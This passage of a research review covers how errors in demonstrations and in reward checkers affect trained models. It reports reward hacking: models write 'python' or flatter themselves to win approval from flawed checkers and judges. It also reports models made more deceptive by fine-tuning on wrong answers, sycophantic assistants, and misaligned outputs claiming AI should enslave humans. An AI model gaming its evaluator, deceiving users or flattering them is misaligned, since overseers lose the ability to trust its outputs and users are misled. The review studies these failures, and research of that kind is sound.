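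The performance of Llama-2 and Qwen2 fell much less when they learned to translate from data in which the researchers had replaced 40 percent of the translations with unrelated sentences. Llama-2's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 52.0 to 50.4, and Qwen2's fell from 44.8 to 42.7. Part of the difference may be that reversed labels all give the same wrong answer, while unrelated sentences are wrong in different ways. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and the results are erratic. On a question-answering task, for example, Llama-2 did worse when 30 percent of the answers were wrong than when 40 percent were.

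Typing and grammar mistakes made little difference, but the researchers had put them in the texts that the models read, not in the answers they copied. This result therefore doesn't show whether a model picks up its demonstrators' spelling.

### Errors that match the model's own

A model is already inclined to give some wrong answers. Khan and Misri (2026) compared such errors with scattered ones in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. Their model, Laya, chooses from a list of options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. After training on 2,818 examples written by another AI, it was right 86.9 percent of the time.

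The researchers then corrupted some of the labels and retrained the model. When they changed 10 percent of the labels to random wrong options, they could not detect a loss. At 20 percent the loss was 3.4 points, and at 40 percent it was 8.7. In the other version, they always replaced a given right answer with the same wrong option, the one to which models trained on clean data gave the highest probability. With 20 percent of the labels changed this way, the loss was 7.4 points.

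This lowered the model's accuracy to about what it had reached with 564 correct examples, so mislabeling a fifth of the data in this way did roughly as much harm as discarding four fifths of it. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and Khan and Misri chose the tempting options using the test questions, which may exaggerate the effect of these errors. The errors were also both tempting and consistent. Pairing each right answer with one arbitrary wrong option would have separated the two properties, but the researchers did not try this.

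*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) gives some evidence that much of the harm from wrong labels comes from their consistency. The paper studies a model that looks up labeled examples when it answers. When all the wrong labels named the same rival option, performance fell 13.2 points more than when they were spread over several. Mislabeling examples also lowered performance by 13.1 points more than deleting them, so including a doubtful demonstration can be worse than leaving it out.

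Tempting errors are common in practice, at least among AI labelers. Khan and Misri had a second AI, from another model family, label the test items independently. It disagreed with the original labels on 3.5 percent of the items. On questions with named options, it disagreed 33 times, and in 16 of those cases it chose the option the researchers had identified as most tempting.

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, propose a measure of this overlap:

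δ = P(training answer wrong | model wrong) − P(training answer wrong | model right).

If δ is positive, the errors in the training signal are concentrated on the questions where the model needs the most help. Kaya and colleagues compared five ways for a model that reads images and text to train itself on questions without an answer key. Four reward the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers or for giving answers it rates highly itself. In the fifth, their own method, the model makes up a question and its answer, then creates an image to fit them. This method's δ was −6.5 percentage points, while the δ values of the other four ranged from 22 to 79. It corrected 14.4 percent of the model's wrong answers, compared with 9.3 percent for the best of the others.

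One of the majority-based methods shows how self-agreement can entrench a mistake. The model tended to call questions about certain photographs "unanswerable" even when they had an answer, and "unanswerable" was its majority answer in 99.2 percent of training steps. But δ can't be the whole explanation, because the method with the highest δ also improved the model more than the other three methods that used rewards. No one planted these errors, and the five methods differ in many other ways.

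### Robots that copy clumsy movements

A person demonstrating a task to a robot can finish it and still move badly. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) at the robotics company AgiBot studied what happens when a model is trained on such flaws. Operators demonstrated the task by steering a two-armed robot to pick up and place blocks. The team then trained four copies of π0.5, a general-purpose robot model, on 100 demonstrations each. The share of demonstrations with needless pauses and detours was 0, 20, 50 or 80 percent, depending on the copy.

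The average path of the robot's wrists was 0.215 meters longer in the worst set of demonstrations than in the cleanest. In the robots trained on those sets, the difference was 0.194 meters, or 90 percent as much. The robots reproduced only about 45 percent of the increase in jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes. Sudden movements probably average out because they come at different moments in different demonstrations, while a long detour has a consistent effect. The robot trained on the set in which 80 percent of demonstrations were flawed took 29 percent longer to finish. In all four cases, the trained robot's path was longer than the average path in its demonstrations.

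Errors that cancel on average don't necessarily cancel for an imitator. In another of the team's experiments, a robot had to pass a test tube from one hand to the other and insert it in a rack. The team shifted the recorded positions of the robot's joints, as if its sensors were miscalibrated. When every demonstration was shifted, the robot succeeded in only 20 percent of attempts, even though the shifts went in opposite directions and added up to zero. No demonstration showed how the true joint positions matched the camera images. When 25 of the 100 demonstrations were accurate and the rest were all shifted in the same direction, the robot succeeded in 66.7 percent of attempts, about as often as when all were accurate (63.3 percent). Each figure is based on 30 attempts.

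The team also tested demonstrations that were correct but that the robot could not have learned from. The operator knew where a block was and reached for it with the nearer hand, but the block was outside the view of the robot's cameras. The trained robot chose the nearer hand half the time, no better than chance. When operators made the robot lean over and look before reaching, it learned to look first and chose the nearer hand in all 30 attempts. Similarly, the tax adviser could write down what she looked up in the caller's file before she answered.

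### Ranking and weighting demonstrators

Robomimic, a benchmark that Mandlekar and colleagues introduced in 2021, has been the standard test for learning from people of mixed skill. Six people operated a simulated robot, and their demonstrations are labeled better, okay or worse. Removing the worst demonstrations can improve the trained robot considerably, but they are hard to find without such labels.

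Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, rank demonstrations by the motion of the robot's hand. They expect unskilled operators to wobble and correct themselves more, so they break the hand's path down into slow and fast oscillations and add up their power. But because the score includes the power at all frequencies, by Parseval's theorem it depends only on the length of the recording and how far the hand is from the origin of the coordinates, not on how smoothly the hand moves. The method may therefore work largely by discarding long demonstrations.

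The method worked in tests where the researchers discarded the lower-ranked half of the demonstrations and trained robots on the rest. It made little difference on Robomimic, where most of the trained robots already did well. With data from 15 people who weren't experts, robots that had exact information about the positions of objects improved from 31 to 86 percent success at placing a can, and from 44 to 79 percent at fitting a nut onto a peg. Robots that relied on cameras also improved on this data, but never got above 34 percent. Across all eight tests, average success rose from 58 to 74 percent, compared with 72 percent when the researchers used human quality labels to choose the demonstrations.

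Sojib and colleagues then asked five residents of a retirement facility to teach a real robot to open a microwave. When trained on all of a resident's demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 15 percent of attempts on average. After the method discarded 40 percent of the demonstrations, the robot's success rate rose to 38 percent. The gains varied, and another ranking method did much better with one resident's data.

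Every ranking method needs a source for its standard of quality. According to Sojib and colleagues, methods such as CUPID and Demo-Score require running a trained robot to check whether it succeeds, which can be expensive or unsafe. Others, including BED and SCIZOR, assume that most demonstrations are good, and one version of S2I starts from a set already known to be good. ILEED estimates each person's skill while it learns to imitate them. Without outside evidence of success, however, such a method may treat a widely shared mistake as skill. Smoothness can also mislead, since someone can carry out the wrong action smoothly, as Sojib and colleagues acknowledge. The tax adviser would likewise look careful and consistent each time she applied last year's threshold.

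Developers can also keep all the demonstrations and give the better ones more weight. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) lists methods that derive the weights from confidence scores, rewards, or a model that distinguishes good demonstrations from bad ones. Most of these methods assign a single weight to a whole demonstration, although people can be good at one part of a task and bad at another.

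*AWLS* (2026) describes a robot that gives more weight to demonstrated actions with a higher advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turns out than the usual one. The researchers mixed clean demonstrations with versions they had added noise to. A plain imitator reproduced both clean and noisy movements, while the weighted robot stayed closer to the clean ones. A third robot, which more directly pursued actions it estimated to be valuable, also shifted toward the clean movements, but a noticeable share of its movements resembled neither type. All the robots got worse as the share of noisy demonstrations grew.

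This third robot shows what can go wrong when developers bring in outside judgments of quality. Weighting demonstrations can only favor behavior that somebody demonstrated, whereas a robot trained to achieve high estimated value can end up doing something nobody demonstrated, which the estimate may rate too highly. The training has then become a form of approval optimization and has the same weaknesses.

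Ranking the demonstrators perfectly isn't enough to beat the best one, since a model that copies only her and samples its answers does no better than she does. To beat her, either the errors in the demonstrations must differ, so that they can cancel out when the model gives its most likely answer, or developers must know who is best on each topic. Developers need an answer key or some other trusted check to learn who is best. Sojib and colleagues measured whether filtering improved their robots, but not whether the robots beat their best demonstrators.

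### How independent real mistakes are

Simulated experts usually err independently, whereas real people's errors are usually correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. By the formula that Kohli used for panels of judges, 100 experts are equivalent to about nine independent ones if their errors are correlated at 0.1, about five at 0.2, and about three at 0.3. Forecasts differ from demonstrations, so this is only a rough guide, but the figures suggest that the 100 simulated experts in the knowledge-graph study were far more useful together than 100 real people would be.

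If AI models write the demonstrations, as they did for Laya, the problem may be worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models. By the same formula, 100 models with that correlation would be equivalent to 1.3 independent ones.

Within a single dataset, planted errors can also do less harm than natural ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 paper by Zhu and colleagues, who found that the language model BERT performed well despite artificial label errors but did much worse with realistic ones, which depend on the particular text. People tend to mislabel confusing texts, often in the same direction, and flipping labels at random doesn't reproduce this pattern.

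In experiments with real demonstrators, by contrast, the people who taught robots made natural mistakes, but the researchers could not control how much these mistakes had in common. They therefore can't tell how much combining demonstrators would still help if more of them shared a misconception. The chess study combines human mistakes with a program that can evaluate every move. It could test this by comparing positions where players blunder in different ways with positions where most of them make the same blunder.

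## Experiments with planted evaluator errors

Researchers can plant errors in an evaluator as well as in demonstrations. They take a checker that is always right, add a known flaw, and train a model to earn higher ratings from the flawed version. They then use the original checker to measure how often the model is right. The checker stands in for a person such as the tax adviser, and is either a program with an answer key or another AI model.

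Using a program in place of a human evaluator leaves a lot out. A program applies its flaw the same way to a hundred thousand answers, whereas a person gets tired, changes her standards, and may become suspicious if every answer starts with the same word. Flattery might sway her, but it has no effect on a program that compares two numbers. Most of these programs also only accept or reject answers, on tasks with a single right answer, because researchers could not otherwise measure true quality so exactly. The experiments can therefore show how a given pattern of errors affects training, but not which patterns of errors people have.

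### Flawed checkers for an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, the models got about 21 and 16 percent of these problems right. At each of 500 training steps, a model made four attempts at each of 64 new problems, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average reward for their problem.

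The researchers added one flaw at a time to a perfect checker. Some flaws were random, such as accepting half of all wrong answers. Others were systematic. One checker rejected right answers that contained a common formatting mark, one accepted any number close enough to the right one, and others accepted any answer that contained a particular word.

Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal if the checker makes practically no errors. It is delayed if true accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends up at about the same level. It plateaus if accuracy rises and then levels off too low, and it collapses if accuracy eventually falls. The table gives each model's accuracy on new problems after training.

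| Flaw in the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
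| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

OLMo's 80.0 percent is still 13.5 points below the ideal run after 500 steps, so calling the effect a "delay" understates it. But the largest losses all come from systematic false positives.

With "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then worked through the problem as before, mostly correctly. Once every attempt contained the word, all four attempts at a problem earned the same reward, so none was above average and the model had nothing more to learn from. With "python", the model replaced its usual solution with something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output containing an arbitrary number, so its answers were wrong.

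Qwen's accuracy fell from 21 percent to under 1 percent, a worse collapse than the idealized formula for approval optimization allows. Wrong answers at best tied with right ones, and under the formula, such ties never lower accuracy below its starting level.

One likely reason is that the formula treats each answer's probability as a separate quantity, whereas a real model produces all its answers with the same parameters. Writing "python" earns the reward on every problem, but each right answer takes a new calculation. An update that reinforces the trick on one problem therefore strengthens it on all of them. The training algorithm may also contribute. Rad and colleagues showed that, in their idealized version of it, the more common of several equally rewarded answers displace the others. They derived this for different right answers under a perfect checker, but the algorithm responds only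 to rewards, so it would treat approved wrong answers the same way.

Systematic false negatives did much less damage because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to repeat English words until the language-detection program no longer classified the text as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. But a model can't avoid false negatives if the checker rejects every answer on some subject. It then gets no reward for any of those answers and learns nothing about the subject.

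### Which false positives a model exploits

To find out why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. For each phrase they measured how often the untrained model used it and whether it tended to go with right answers. They call the second quantity conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the outputs y that contain the trigger t.

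The advantage A\*(y) is how far an attempt's true score is above the average for attempts at the same problem, in standard deviations. If one attempt in four is right, the right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. A phrase that appears only in wrong attempts therefore has a negative conditional advantage, a pattern that four of the phrases show.

| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
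|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that go with right answers spread whether they are common or rare, because training on right answers spreads them anyway, and the result is a plateau. A common phrase that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", for example, the model kept repeating its instructions and never gave an answer. A rare phrase that goes with wrong answers tends to disappear. Ordinary right answers also earn the reward, and as the model produces more of them, it probably drops the phrase before training can reinforce it much.

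The checker's error rate at the start of training does little to predict how well training goes. The checkers that accepted answers containing "to the result" or "reason step by" began with similar error rates, since the phrases were about equally common, but one run ended at 68 percent accuracy and the other at 2 percent. Training with a checker that accepted a random half of all wrong answers produced better results than either. In another test, the researchers took the checker that accepted nearly right answers and halved the range it accepted, so that it erred only above the right answer or only below it. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because errors on one side teach the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

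Whether a checker's flaw is dangerous depends partly on the model being trained. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote the word, and training went about as well as with a perfect checker. Flaws that are hard to trigger on purpose also did less harm. A checker that accepted wrong answers of a certain length mostly just delayed training, except when that length was around 300, which is about how long the model's answers became anyway.

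How consistently the checker errs also matters. When the "python" flaw worked only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the flaw at all, and training was close to ideal. Gupta and Joshi, in their survey of 58 studies, say this happened because the trigger's conditional advantage was too low. That can't be quite right, because conditional advantage depends on whether answers are truly correct, not on how often the checker errs.

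Comparing average rewards explains the results better. If the flaw works with probability f, a wrong answer containing "python" earns f on average and a right answer earns 1. At f = 1, once the model uses the trigger, a right answer earns no more than a wrong one. At f = 0.8, a right answer still earns 0.2 more, which would explain Qwen's recovery. At f = 0.5, the trick earns more than honest attempts only while fewer than half of those attempts are right. That is true early in training, so the model could still have picked up the trick, but its arithmetic presumably improved before the trick had spread. By the same reasoning, an adviser who looks up half of the citations she grades may be much safer than one who looks up none.

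The main results held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same pattern. However, all the experiments used a single arithmetic task with flaws that the researchers invented.

### Random errors and their limits

If a checker's errors are random, theory predicts that whether a model learns depends on J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs. The model solved 12.8 percent of problems before training and 20.8 percent after training with accurate rewards. At J = 0.7 it reached 18.6 percent, at J = 0 it barely improved, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.2 percent. At J = 0.3 the type of error also mattered. The model reached 16.0 percent when every error was a correct program rejected, and 14.6 percent when every error was an incorrect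 program accepted.

The best-known result on random errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that wrong attempts at those problems earned 1 and right attempts earned 0. With 40 percent of the problems reversed, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.0 percent, compared with a peak of 75.9 percent with accurate rewards. J is only 0.2 at that error rate, but the 60 percent of problems with correct rewards outweigh the rest. Training failed at 50 percent, where the rewards carry no information.

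The same treatment ruined another model. Llama-3.1-8B dropped to zero accuracy when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30 percent of questions, although J was then 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning. They attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning. Qwen, in their view, had already learned to reason before this training and needed only a push toward using that ability. As evidence, they rewarded Qwen merely for phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking any answers, and its accuracy peaked at 70.2 percent. (It later declined, because the model kept reconsidering its solution until it ran out of space to give an answer.)

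The choice of test may also help explain Qwen's tolerance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that even random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama gained little or got worse. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete the text for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. Such contamination can't explain everything, though. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), the effect depends on how good the model already is at the task, and both Qwen and Llama improved with random rewards on some logic tasks.

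The effect of random errors also depends on how they are grouped, and the evidence conflicts on which grouping does more harm. Lv and colleagues reversed the grades of all answers to a question because they thought that reversing single answers would do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that reversing single results did more harm on a programming task. The model's best score was 0.900 without planted errors, 0.891 when all the results for 10 percent of problems were reversed, and 0.864 when 10 percent of individual programs' results were reversed. This may be because a good model often gets every attempt at a problem right. Reversing all of those results leaves the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from them, while reversing one gives a correct program a lower reward than the others. Plesner and colleagues ran some of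 these settings only once or twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Some losses from random errors were much larger. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which randomly reversed rewards lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The models were trained for a fixed length with a KL penalty, but without a common safeguard that limits the size of each update. Adding the safeguard recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the loss came from the training method.

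### Wrong answer keys

A checker can also apply its rules perfectly but have the wrong answer in its key. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a wrong key misleads a model only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer. They call such a key active. If the model never gives that answer, the key is inactive: every attempt at the question fails, and the model learns nothing from it.

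Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 800 math problems with a growing share of wrong answer keys. The scores are averages over six math tests, on which the model scored 24.8 before this training.

| Wrong keys | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90 percent inactive errors, the model had only 80 usable problems, but they were enough to raise its score by 11 points. With 90 percent active errors, it scored lower than before training. The measurements are noisy, as the near tie at 50 percent shows, but on tests outside mathematics the active errors did clearly more harm at that level too (49.1 compared with 57.2).

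Active errors do not always cause a collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes runs in which the researchers replaced the right answer with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the answer keys were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, probably because they had memorized the wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite another study of such errors in which the performance loss grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong keys to 9.8 points when all the keys were wrong.

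Wrong answer keys are systematic errors that the model can produce, yet they do less damage than rewarding the word "python". This may be because each wrong key applies to only one question. A model can only memorize such errors one by one, because no single trick earns the reward on every question.

### Biased judges

Open-ended work has no answer key to check against. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score answers against a list of criteria, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature. The features were particular words, a rigid format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They tested each feature on an instruction-following task and a health-advice task, using the judge's score without the bonus as their measure of true quality.

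The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did in the other two, perhaps because it hardly ever produced the favored feature by chance. As in the arithmetic experiments, the model started exploiting a bias sooner if good answers tended to have the favored feature. It began exploiting the bonus for particular words at step 116 on the instruction-following task, where answers with those words were slightly more likely to be good, and at step 460 on the health task, where they were less likely to be good.

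Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. On a test of health advice, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that favored self-praise. A different evaluation might have missed the harm. The model that learned self-praise while training on instruction following scored almost 10 points below the cleanly trained model on an instruction-following test, but 2 points above it on Arena-Hard, where another AI compares answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored some of the same things as the biased training judge.

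### Checkers with flaws nobody planted

Training against evaluators whose flaws were not planted has led to the same range of outcomes. Most of the following cases come from Gupta and Joshi's survey. One AI judge tended to approve answers that merely sounded like the start of reasoning. After training against it, 94 percent of a model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seed, so chance decided whether the model found the flaw. A third evaluator scored the individual steps of a solution, and a small model trained to raise those scores fell from 71 to 31 percent on school mathematics.

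Other flaws did little harm. A model trained with a rule-based checker that wrongly rejected right answers because of their format scored 51.8 percent, compared with 54.5 percent after researchers repaired those errors. The leaky program tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also did little harm, even though close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. In a follow-up run twice as long, the share of wrong programs that passed still did not grow.

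Plesner and colleagues replaced their program tests with AI models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. A model trained against a 30-billion-parameter checker scored 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests, but one trained against a 4-billion-parameter checker scored only 0.704. The smaller checker was less accurate and also made different kinds of errors, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

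Lv and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a human overseer. They trained reward models on people's ratings of answers to open-ended questions, stopping at different points so that the reward models agreed with the raters 65, 75 or 85 percent of the time. Language models trained with the 75 and 85 percent reward models performed about equally well. The one trained with the 65 percent reward model was clearly worse, and its losses to the 85 percent version exceeded its wins by 25 percent of comparisons. The agreement rates don't count the raters' own mistakes.

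### The same errors in demonstrations

In the experiments with flawed demonstrations, the damage depended on how many examples were wrong and whether they were wrong in the same way. When a fifth of its labels were wrong, for example, the decision model Laya lost 4 more points if the errors were consistent and tempting than if they were random. Changing one word in a checker made a much larger difference, between 64.3 and 0.6 percent.

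A perfect imitator that sampled its answers would have used the trigger phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" as often as the untrained OLMo did. Approval optimization instead made the model use the more common phrase habitually, which eliminated nearly all of its accuracy, while the other phrase did almost no harm.

Yang and colleagues point out that approval optimization also has an advantage. An imitator learns from every wrong demonstration, including mistakes it would never have made by itself, but a model trained for approval is unaffected by a wrong key that it never matches. For example, a checker that would have accepted anything containing "python" had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

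The experiments compared here used different tasks, models and errors. The evidence on checkers is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. None of the experiments described here trained both an imitator and an approval-seeking model on the same overseer's errors.

For the helpline, an audit of the adviser's mistakes can predict more about a model trained to imitate the adviser than about one trained on the adviser's approval. If a supervisor finds that 5 percent of the adviser's written answers are wrong, a model that imitates those answers by sampling should be wrong at least about that often, and probably not much more often on similar questions. If the supervisor finds that the adviser approves 5 percent of wrong drafts, a model trained on that approval could be nearly perfect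 or nearly useless. To tell which, the supervisor would have to know what the wrongly approved drafts have in common and whether the model can learn to write more like them.

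## Tests of inherited dishonesty and learned deception

Suppose the helpline's model wrongly tells a caller that she can deduct her commuting costs. The adviser may have made this mistake in her demonstrations, or the model may have picked it up from the internet, where many people repeat it. Or it may have learned that callers give higher ratings to good news.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is probable given the text a model trained on. One of its examples is the claim that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis. The term doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as when GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that had learned more from the same text would be less likely to make that mistake but more likely to repeat the claim about knuckles.

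*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with someone who is wrong. Agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for a correction or a qualification. Deception means giving someone a false belief on purpose. Because nobody can observe a model's purpose, researchers often use a weaker definition, under which a model deceives when it asserts something that contradicts the information it has.

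Tests differ in how much they reveal about intent. Comparing an answer with the facts can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Changing the opinion a user expresses shows whether the answer depends on the listener. If a model answers a neutral question correctly and then contradicts itself under pressure, ignorance is an unlikely explanation, but the contradiction may still be a reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that fine-tuning a model to lie changes its actions, not its beliefs. The model may learn to give false answers in certain situations without any strategy for misleading people. A model's written reasoning can provide more evidence, though it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

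### Misconceptions copied from people

Lin and colleagues' test, also called TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tested the early questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" counted.

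The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question answered 94 percent truthfully. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

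The theory of imitation predicts this result for a myth that most writers share, because the models gave their most likely answers. A small model hasn't learned the text well enough to repeat the myth. But the larger models might also have made errors because of how the questions were phrased. To check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these questions. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference, so most of the errors probably came from the misconceptions.

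The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published in 2025 by the test's creators, reports that the most truthful models were often the most capable ones. It estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, was close to human level on a version with two options per question. Even base models, which have only learned to predict text, now seem to improve with size. They still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training on example answers and ratings makes models more truthful.

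It is less clear why base models improved. Larger ones may be better at recognizing when a text calls for facts and when it calls for folklore. They may also have been trained on the test, since *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that TruthfulQA has leaked into training data.

The answer options in the multiple-choice versions can also give away which one is correct. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6 percent on the original version without using the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so picking the odd one out worked well. TruthfulQA's creators replaced that version with the two-option one and found that models scored similarly on both, so the models had probably not relied much on these patterns. But according to *judging by the cover*, a simple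 statistical model can still tell true from false answers in the new version from features such as length and number of negations. TruthfulQA is therefore better evidence about the models of 2021 than about current ones.

### How far bad demonstrations spread

A model that imitates wrong answers can become dishonest in situations its demonstrations never covered. The best-known case is the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that after GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, about 20 percent of its answers on unrelated tasks were misaligned, up from none. Some of those answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans, which is harmful but not necessarily dishonest.

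In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied dishonesty by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on code, mathematics or medical answers that were correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong. They then used two tests whose prompts give the model a reason to lie, such as a request to advertise a product with a known safety problem. MASK compares the model's answers under this pressure with its answers when asked directly for the facts. DeceptionBench compares the model's final answer with its written reasoning. The table gives the share of deceptive answers on DeceptionBench, where the original model scored 26.9 percent.

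| Subject of the training answers | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

On one part of MASK, training on wrong mathematics lowered the honesty score from 56.9 to 34.3, and training on wrong medical answers lowered it from 55.1 to 38.0. But on another part, the model trained on wrong mathematics became more honest. General ability hardly changed when the researchers mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training data, so a standard test of ability would not have revealed the problem.

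Hu and colleagues also report that very few bad examples are enough to make a model less honest. When 1 percent of the examples were wrong medical answers, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MASK fell by 25 percent, and Llama's fell by 8 percent. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, in which dangerous answers stayed rare until about half of the examples were wrong, but the two groups measured different things. The results are also erratic when the share of bad examples is small. On DeceptionBench, Llama was less deceptive with 5 percent bad examples (21.1 percent) than with none (25.7 percent), and its deception showed no clear increase until the share reached 30 percent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeats the conclusion that 1 to 5 percent is enough, but it comes from the same laboratory.

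Demonstrations of bad character can have a similar effect. *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to show narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits. The original models lied about 34 percent of the time in a separate game where they could benefit from lying, and the fine-tuned ones lied about 48 percent of the time. The narcissistic models lied the most, about 54 percent of the time.

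Most of these experiments used bad examples invented by researchers or AI models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, suggests that natural human errors are less dangerous. Training on data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Misalignment was also easy to reverse, and 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it in a model trained on insecure code. An adviser who makes honest mistakes about home offices is therefore unlikely to make the helpline's model lie habitually, though nobody has tested that exact case.

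### Sycophancy in human ratings

Sharma and colleagues tested five commercial and open assistants from 2023, all trained on human ratings. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when a user challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27 percent when the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure. When a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error in discussing it, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

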